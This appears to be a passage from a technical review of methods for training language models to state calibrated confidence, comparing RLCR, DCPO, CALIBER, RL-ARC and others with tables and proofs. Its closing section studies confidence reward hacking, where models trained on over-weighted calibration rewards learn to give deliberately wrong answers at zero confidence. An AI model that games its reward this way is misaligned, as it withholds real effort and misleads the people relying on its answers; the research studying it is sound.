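| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Token probability | 0.316 | 0.780 | 59.6% |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
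| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
| LACIE | 0.120 | 0.720 | not reported |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Stated, after Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more. Afterwards it used a wider range of numbers. Its stated confidence was then almost as well calibrated as the probe's, and separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among ten samples did, while needing only one pass. Of the two methods that Leng and colleagues designed for RLHF, PPO-C was worse than the original model on all three measures, and PPO-M was slightly better on ECE but worse on the other two. However, the developers of a competing method ran this comparison.

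The prompt for the probe asked only for an answer, and the model answered fewer questions correctly with that prompt. The two AUROCs therefore come from different sets of answers, which may explain part of the difference between 0.859 and 0.817.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, again on TriviaQA.

| Model | ECE, before | ECE, after | ECE, probe | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, probe |
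|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.677 | 0.879 | 0.850 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.533 | 0.148 | 0.019 | 0.598 | 0.907 | 0.798 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.130 | 0.099 | 0.582 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.321 | 0.092 | 0.030 | 0.562 | 0.865 | 0.869 |

AUROC rose to about 0.87 or more for all four models, but only Llama came close to perfect calibration. The smaller Qwen had the highest AUROC and the worst ECE. Rounding to tenths can't explain an ECE of 0.148, so training evidently stopped short of the optimum. A rescaling curve fitted on held-out answers could probably remove much of the remaining calibration error, since the ranking is already good.

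They also trained the original Llama on QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with several right answers each. The model lists the answers it knows and gives a separate confidence for each. Its ECE fell from 0.532 to 0.082 and its AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.695. This kind of training can teach a model to give different confidences to right and wrong answers to the same question. However, the reported AUROC seems to pool the answers to all questions, so it doesn't show how well the model learned to do this.

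### Transfer to multiple-choice questions

To test transfer, Bani-Harouni and colleagues took the model trained on TriviaQA and gave it multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and medicine (MedQA).

| Measure | Stated, before training | Probe | Stated, after Rewarding Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.482 | 0.293 |
| AUROC, CommonsenseQA | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.639 |
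| ECE, MedQA | 0.448 | 0.210 | 0.115 |
| AUROC, MedQA | 0.508 | 0.551 | 0.665 |

The trained model's confidence transferred better than the probe's on every measure. But its AUROC was about 0.2 lower than on TriviaQA, and its ECE on CommonsenseQA was no better than before training. The model got 71.6% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, so stating full confidence every time would have given it an ECE of 0.284. Its actual ECE was 0.293, so some of its confidences must have been too low. Steyvers and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini may have had the same problem with TruthfulQA.

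Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that a model trained on constructed confidence labels is limited by the quality of those labels. A scoring-rule reward avoids this limit because the only labels it uses are whether each answer is right or wrong. The model's calibration still depends on the training questions, since they determine how often the answers given at each confidence level are right.

### What the proof guarantees

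The proof applies to a model that maximizes expected reward on the training distribution. Training can fall short of that maximum, and it can also overfit the training examples. Antunes and colleagues trained a decision model with proper scoring rules at every stage. On new synthetic multiple-choice questions, its average confidence was 86.5% but its accuracy was 67.8%, with an ECE of 0.188. Applying a temperature fitted on separate data reduced the ECE to 0.033 but increased the model's log loss on public datasets, in one case from 0.123 to 0.232.

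Gan and colleagues found a different kind of overconfidence in SanSi, a model that runs its input through the same layers up to eight times. They applied a proper scoring rule to the probabilities after every pass, but calibration improved only up to the third pass. After that, most answers soon stopped changing while confidence kept rising, and the ECE increased from 0.082 after three passes to 0.093 after eight.

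The proof also takes the true probability $p$ as given. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define $p$ as the likelihood that the model is right given its internal knowledge, and acknowledge that nobody can observe it directly. Damani and colleagues point out that once a model has written its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 1 or 0. A value such as 0.7 makes sense only for a predictor with limited information or computing power.

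If $I$ stands for the information that the model uses to choose its confidence, the best confidence is

$$q = P(y = 1 \mid I)$$

and the expected Brier reward is then $-\mathbb{E}[\,q(1-q)\,]$. When $I$ contains only the subject of the question, the best confidence is the success rate in that subject. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, Model A, which always stated 0.6, would earn −0.24 on average, and Model B, which stated 0.9 or 0.3, would earn −0.15. Each earns the most it can with the information it uses.

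The reward does encourage a model to use more information. Model B gets 15 of its 50 low-confidence questions right. Suppose a signal identifies ten of these 50 that the model always gets right. The model could then state a confidence of 1 on those ten and 0.125 on the other forty, of which it gets five right, and its average reward would rise from −0.15 to −0.09. The signal could be an internal sense of certainty about the answer, or a feature of the question that an outside observer could use just as well, such as the fame of the person it mentions. If both identify the same ten questions, the model earns the same reward using either, and training favours whichever is easier for it to learn.

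The rise in AUROC on MedQA from 0.508 to 0.665 shows that the model learned more than its success rates on types of trivia question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues take the transfer results as a sign that the model has developed a general awareness of its confidence. But a model that had learned to recognize hard questions in general could improve in the same way, and the experiments include no outside predictor trained on the same questions and marks to test this explanation.

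## Rewarding correct answers and calibrated confidence together

RLVR makes a model's answers better but its confidence worse. A scoring rule applied only to the stated number improves the confidence and leaves the answers as they were. Damani and colleagues put both goals into one reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With confidence $q$ and outcome $y$ as before, the reward is

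$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

An answer given with confidence $q$ earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and loses $q^2$ if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

### Why the likeliest answer pays best

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

As with the Brier score alone, the best confidence is $q = p$. The average reward is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so a model that states this confidence gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose "Canberra" has a 60% chance of being right and "Sydney" has a 30% chance. If the model states those probabilities as its confidence, "Canberra" gets an average reward of 0.36 and "Sydney" gets 0.09. Answering "Canberra" with 100% confidence gets an average of only 0.20.

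A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a perfect Brier score, but under RLCR it earns 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work, provided the penalty is bounded and correctness has enough weight in the reward.

### How the training works

The model writes four labelled parts in a fixed order: its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An additional reward, which has the same weight as the calibration reward, trains the model to follow this format.

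The training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of responses to each question, 32 here, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Damani and colleagues left this step out because they thought that might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration.

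They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets. The first was a modified HotpotQA with 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs. Answering a question requires facts from two specific paragraphs. The eight provided included both of these for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. The second dataset was 15,000 problems from Big-Math, all with numerical answers that a program can check reliably.

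### Results on factual questions

The table shows results for the models trained on HotpotQA. They answered new HotpotQA questions, with both paragraphs present, and questions from six other datasets. The classifier is a second copy of the base model that Damani and colleagues fine-tuned with log loss to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
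|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The RLVR model put nearly all its confidences between 0.9 and 1, while the RLCR model used the whole range. However, the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.62, so its confidences are only moderately informative about which answers are right.

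On the other datasets the average hides large differences.

| Dataset | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR stated | ECE, classifier | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
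| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

RLCR has a lower average ECE than the classifier only when SimpleQA is included. Over the other five datasets, RLCR averages 0.18 and the classifier 0.16. AUROC is better evidence for RLCR, which scores higher on all six datasets, although its leads on GPQA and MATH-500 are well within the error bars.

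The calibration errors also go in opposite directions. On SimpleQA, where the model is right 12% of the time, an ECE of 0.34 must come mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, where it is right 91% of the time, an ECE of 0.30 must come mostly from underconfidence. The model's confidence seems to change too little between easy and hard datasets, as if training had kept it near the success rate the model had there. The RLVR model looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it states high confidence on every dataset and is usually right on this one.

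RLCR also worked on two other starting models, though less completely. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after RLVR and 0.09 after RLCR, but its AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.36 after RLVR and 0.23 after RLCR, and its AUROC after RLCR was also only 0.58.

### The missing baseline

The RLVR model's probability for its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. Each figure has an error margin of 0.04, so neither is clearly better. The answer probability had a very high ECE, but Platt scaling or isotonic regression, fitted on held-out HotpotQA questions, could have removed most of that error. Damani and colleagues did not test this. Their results therefore don't show that, within the training domain, RLCR separates right answers from wrong ones better than an ordinary RLVR model with this simple correction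 would.

Outside that domain, RLCR has an advantage that rescaling could not provide. The answer probability had an AUROC of 0.50 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.73 and 0.60 for RLCR. On the two mathematics datasets, the answer probability was again slightly better (0.79 against 0.72 on MATH-500, and 0.78 against 0.74 on GSM8K).

### The reward and the written analysis

RLCR differs from RLVR in its reward and in having the model write an analysis of uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two differences, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and the RLVR model to write one.

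| Model | Tokens per response, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement comes from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR keeps most of its calibration at less than half the length.

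The analysis may also add little to what the solution already shows. Damani and colleagues trained some classifiers to predict correctness from the RLCR model's full responses, with the stated confidence removed, and others from the RLVR model's responses, which contain no analysis. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either kind of response. The analysis helped only smaller classifiers, which were apparently less able to find a solution's weak points on their own.

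Damani and colleagues also tried training the confidence separately. They took the finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence, much as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did with their logarithmic reward. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that the RLVR model may have been a poor starting point because its outputs had become too uniform, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. They also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. The resulting model had an AUROC of 0.61 but an ECE of 0.31, since with such a reward the model learns only whether its confidence is above or below one threshold.

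### Mathematics and the warm-up

After training on Big-Math, the RLCR model still wrote generic analyses that seldom referred to particular steps of a solution. Damani and colleagues therefore added a short round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write analyses of 500 of the base model's solutions, without confidence scores.

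| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR, classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| The same, with an extra instruction | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.21 |

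The warm-up let RLCR catch up with the classifier at ranking answers to mathematical problems, where it had been clearly worse, but accuracy on the other datasets dropped by seven points. Damani and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. They had first suspected that the fine-tuning had made it forget what it knew. Adding an instruction not to write arbitrary numbers in that field when the question wasn't mathematical restored six of the seven points but undid part of the gain in calibration.

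### Confidence in contradictory answers

If a question has one right answer, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 1. A model that answers "Sydney" at 0.8 in one response and "Canberra" at 0.7 in another is too confident in at least one of them. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's sums clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets its sums exceeded 1, although by less than the RLVR model's, and it still gave high confidence to several incompatible answers.

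Even so, when Damani and colleagues took a vote among several responses and weighted each by its confidence, the winning answer was right more often than in a plain majority vote.

RLCR scores each response separately, so no part of the reward checks one response's confidence against another's. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, have the model write several answers in a single response, each with its own confidence. For a patient with fever who is coughing blood, their model offers tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. With $K$ answers, the reward is

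$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

which is the RLCR reward when $K = 1$. If only one answer can be right, the format reward also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1. This rules out contradictions within a response by decree, whatever the model has learned about the question.

Puri and colleagues compared this method with sampling separate responses from an RLCR model, using Qwen3-8B for both. On medical cases that can have several acceptable diagnoses, a set of three answers contained 0.77 correct ones on average, against 0.65 for separate responses, and took 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single RLCR answer. On programming tasks, however, the first answer's accuracy rose from 27% to 48%. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the set as a whole, which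 they measure by comparing the combined confidence with how often at least one answer is right.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

The $p^2$ result describes the best possible outcome of training but does not guarantee that a model reaches it. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. Suppose a model's more confident responses are right more often. A training step that makes right responses more likely then also raises the model's average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering that confidence, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration partly cancel.

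However, their proof treats accuracy as fixed. The same step also raises accuracy, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows only if confidence rises faster.

The reward formula could reduce accuracy in another way. At confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.2 at 0.1, whereas under RLVR it is always 1. The model may therefore learn less from its rare correct answers on hard questions, where low confidence is appropriate.

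Ma and colleagues propose DCPO, which rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. The target for the confidence combines the correctness of the answer with the share of correct answers in its group, because a single 1 or 0 is a noisy signal. On five sets of math problems, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO was as accurate as with RLVR and 4.3% more accurate than with RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128 after.

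Three later papers by other researchers compare RLCR and RLVR on mathematics while testing new methods: *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The test problems differ from paper to paper, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

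| Experiment | Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere model, 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
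| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere model, 30B | 83.3% | 82.6% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Calibration improved in every row. Accuracy usually fell by two points or less, and Wang and colleagues found a small gain. They also ran DCPO on Qwen3-8B, the model Ma and colleagues had used, where it was slightly less accurate than RLCR (64.7% against 65.3%). These results are hard to reconcile with a general conflict between accuracy and calibration. But RLCR sometimes lowers accuracy substantially. The distilled Llama lost more than seven points, and the 30B Cohere model, after training on mathematics, got 42.8% of the GPQA science questions right with RLCR and 59.9% with RLVR.

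### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has a model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering, and scores each confidence against a different target. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves such a question, so a Brier-type score compares its first confidence with the share of correct answers in the group. After answering, it can judge the particular solution, so its second confidence is scored against whether that answer is correct.

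The CALIBER paper compares its method with simplified versions of earlier ones, all trained on Big-Math in the same way. None of these versions used separate rewards for different parts of the response, so they differ only in when the model states its confidence and in the target for that confidence. The table shows results on new Big-Math problems.

| When the model states confidence | Target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
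|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After (RLCR) | This answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| After | Group's success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| After | Half of each, as in DCPO | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Before | Group's success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Both, scored after (CALIBER) | One target each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

With the 7B model, CALIBER was clearly the best calibrated. With the 30B model it had little advantage on familiar problems, and RLCR's Brier score was slightly better (0.110 against 0.115). On other datasets, CALIBER had a lower ECE than RLCR at both model sizes, for example 0.025 against 0.130 on GPQA with the 30B model.

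The target in the second row is the group's success rate, which is the same for a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so it gives the model no reward for telling them apart. Yet with the 7B model it led to a higher AUROC than RLCR. A model can evidently reach an AUROC of 0.8 across a mixed set of problems by judging how difficult the questions are, so RLCR's own scores don't show that it taught the model to judge individual answers.

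CALIBER's two numbers show more directly that the model uses its solution to revise its confidence, though the average revision is small. On the three unfamiliar datasets, the 7B model's confidence changed between the question and the answer, rising by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and falling by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether their placement matters. The swapped version was about as well calibrated as CALIBER for the 7B model on familiar problems (0.024 against 0.028), but worse calibrated for both models on all three unfamiliar datasets.

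Training the first confidence was difficult. All responses in a group share its target, so if they also state similar confidences, their rewards hardly differ, which gives GRPO little signal. The stated confidences collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues had to start by training the first confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with the 7B model.

### Confidence in the reasoning

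Lee and Lee ask for two numbers as well, one for the answer ($q$) and one for the reasoning that led to it ($r$). They want to prevent high confidence in an answer that the model reached by reasoning it should doubt. RL-ARC subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\lambda_1 (q-r)^2 \ \text{ for a right answer,} \qquad \lambda_2\, r^2 \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

After a right answer, the penalty pulls the two confidences together. After a wrong one, it lowers confidence in the reasoning.

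No grader checks the reasoning, so $r$ depends on the same right-or-wrong marks as $q$. The penalty also means that the reward is no longer proper. Suppose both weights are 1 and the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is then highest at $r = pq$ and

$$q = \frac{p}{1+p(1-p)}$$

A model that is right 70% of the time gets the most reward by stating a confidence of about 0.58. Smaller weights reduce this bias, but it is always towards underconfidence.

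A bias of this kind could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, and Lee and Lee's results fit that explanation. On unfamiliar datasets, RL-ARC lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the distilled Llama, while their AUROC stayed at 0.54 and 0.64. RL-ARC also helped Qwen3-8B rank its answers better, raising AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar datasets and from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics. The other two models' AUROC on mathematics rose by only 0.02 and 0.01. RL-ARC was more accurate than RLCR in every comparison, and it recovered most of the accuracy the distilled Llama had lost on mathematics, bringing it to 56.7%.

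### A few high numbers to start from

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three recent models and found that the models almost always stated one of a few high confidence values. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated confidence below 0.5, and the pattern was the same for right and wrong answers.

Such a habit is hard to train away. Treat the confidence as a choice among fixed values, where value $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and expected reward $u_i$, and let $J$ be the average reward over all values. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient on the logit of value $i$ is

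$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

so a value that the model rarely writes barely gains, however good it would be. Suppose the right confidence is 0.3, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the rest. Under the Brier reward, the push towards 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model wrote each value half the time, the push would be about 0.11, or 25 times as strong.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. The model changed how often it gave each of its few usual confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. It still could not adjust its confidence to the difficulty of the problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

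Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and label each response with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the responses are right, a right one gets a label of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. The labels now distinguish right responses from wrong ones but still average 0.4, the best single confidence for the question. Since 61% of the labels were exactly 0 or 1, they drew the same number of examples for each label value. The model learns confidence from all these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

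| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Fine-tuning alone made the model worse at ranking its answers on unfamiliar datasets, but the reinforcement learning that followed more than reversed the decline. CalibSFT also improved calibration, AUROC and accuracy on both groups of datasets when Wang and colleagues combined it with four other reinforcement learning methods, including DCPO and the one from *Rewarding Doubt*.

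### Overconfidence from the algorithm

Even with a proper reward, the training algorithm can make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used a logarithmic reward to train models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes in synthetic data and biological experiments. GRPO made the models highly overconfident. Models trained with PPO were well calibrated, and so were those trained with RLOO, which compares responses within a group as GRPO does. GRPO's division by the standard deviation caused the miscalibration, which disappeared when Bereket and Leskovec removed that step.

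Suppose, for example, that an event occurs 90% of the time and the model's forecasts are close to 0.9. All responses in a group face the same outcome and differ only in their forecasts. If the event occurs, a forecast that is higher by 0.01 earns about 0.011 more reward. If it doesn't, the same forecast earns about 0.105 less. The event occurs nine times as often as not, so the gains and losses roughly cancel and the forecasts stay near 0.9. But dividing by the standard deviation gives the rewards the same spread in every group, so the rare large loss counts no more than the frequent small gain. Nine updates then raise the forecast for every one that lowers it by the same amount, and the forecasts move towards 1. A penalty on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome has the same effect.

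This problem can also arise with questions that have fixed answers. If a model always gives the same answers to a hundred questions, gets eighty right and cannot tell which, the responses in each group are all right or all wrong, as with a random event. GRPO with the division would then push the model's confidence from 0.8 towards 1. Damani and colleagues trained without the division, as did Finlay and colleagues. The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues describe includes it, which may partly explain why confidence in their RLCR runs stayed at a few high values.

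## When a calibration reward pays for wrong answers

A model that answers "banana" when asked for the capital of Australia, and states a confidence of 0, is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier penalty is zero, which an honest answer achieves only if it is right and the model states complete certainty. A reward that puts too much weight on calibration can therefore teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they include refusals that the grader marks as wrong. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes responses that earn more reward more likely.

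RLCR subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. Suppose a developer multiplies the penalty by a weight $k$:

$$R = y - k(q-y)^2$$

An honest attempt that is right with probability $p$, with $p$ as its stated confidence, earns on average

$$p - kp(1-p)$$

A deliberate error with zero confidence earns 0. If the model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, an honest attempt with 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average when $k=1$, as in RLCR, but −0.12 when $k=2$. An honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only when $p$, the model's chance of being right, is above $1-1/k$, which is 0.5 for $k=2$ and 0.75 for $k=4$.

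The logarithmic rule is more dangerous. If the reward is 1 for a right answer plus the logarithmic score, an honest attempt earns

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.648. When the Brier score is the only reward, an honest attempt earns $-p(1-p)$, so failing deliberately earns a higher reward on every question the model isn't certain to get right.

These break-even points assume that the model states the right confidence when it makes an honest attempt, but models usually start training overconfident. If a model always states 0.95 and $k=2$, its attempts earn less than a deliberate error unless they are right about 64% of the time. Under RLCR, they still need to be right 47.5% of the time. However, an RLCR model can always earn more than a deliberate error by trying and lowering its stated confidence, whereas with $k=2$, no stated confidence makes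 an attempt worthwhile on a question that the model gets right less than half the time.

### Three conditions

Tan and colleagues describe a reward with two functions, $f(q)$ for a right answer given with confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. They require the reward to have three properties.

| Condition | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Higher confidence earns more when right and less when wrong | $f$ rises with $q$ and $g$ falls |
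| Proper scoring | The true probability is the best confidence to state | $p f(q) + (1-p) g(q)$ is highest at $q=p$ |
| Best effort | A better chance of being right earns more | $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$ rises with $p$ |

Proper scoring already implies interpretability, so only best effort needs a separate check. At the best confidence, a small change in $q$ makes no difference to the expected reward, which means that

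$$p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p) = 0$$

When one differentiates $V(p)$, these two terms therefore cancel and leave

$$V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$$

Best effort holds as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, $f - g$ is smallest at zero confidence, so checking that $f(0) \ge g(0)$ is enough.

For the weighted Brier reward, $f(0) = 1-k$ and $g(0) = 0$, so the condition holds only if $k$ is at most 1. RLCR uses $k=1$, the largest value allowed. With $k=2$, a right answer at zero confidence loses one point, while a wrong answer loses none. The logarithmic reward penalizes right answers at very low confidence even more. At a confidence of about 0.005, the lowest that the models in Tan and colleagues' experiments could state, a right answer loses 4.3 points.

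### Adding up abstention thresholds

The quiz from Kalai and colleagues, with its penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, leads to the same family of rewards. Summing its points over all thresholds $t$, weighted by $2(1-t)$, gives the RLCR reward. A deliberate error gains nothing because, in the quiz, a confidence of zero means abstaining at every threshold, which earns 0 whether or not the answer is right.

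Tan and colleagues also prove the converse, that every reward meeting the three conditions, even if only in their weak form, which allows ties, is a weighted sum over thresholds plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the constant for right answers at least as large. RLVR's reward of 1 or 0 puts no weight on any threshold and consists only of the constant for right answers. RLCR puts three quarters of its weight on thresholds below 0.5.

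A developer could also put the threshold in the prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training example, told the model the scoring rule, and rewarded it accordingly. A model that learned this well would refuse more often at a high threshold than at a low one. Wrong answers became rarer during training, but the model refused about equally often at every threshold. The size of the penalties may partly explain this, since a wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 99 points at 0.99.

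*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites this failure and proposes RLEC, which trains models to follow a confidence target in the prompt. RLCR instead trains the model to state its confidence as a number, and someone else has to decide how high it must be to act on.

### Which rewards made models fail

Damani and colleagues had shown in theory that adding a logarithmic score to the reward for correctness could favour wrong answers. Tan and colleagues tested whether this happens in training. They trained their main model, Qwen 2.5 3B, separately on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematical problems. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions come with both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. The table shows accuracy after training.

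| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath | BigMath | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 42.4% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=1$ (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 66.8% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 63.4% | 64.7% |
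| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training with the log score alone also reduced accuracy to about zero everywhere. With $k=2$, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and more than half on the hard ones. This fits the prediction that failing earns more reward than trying where success is unlikely. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

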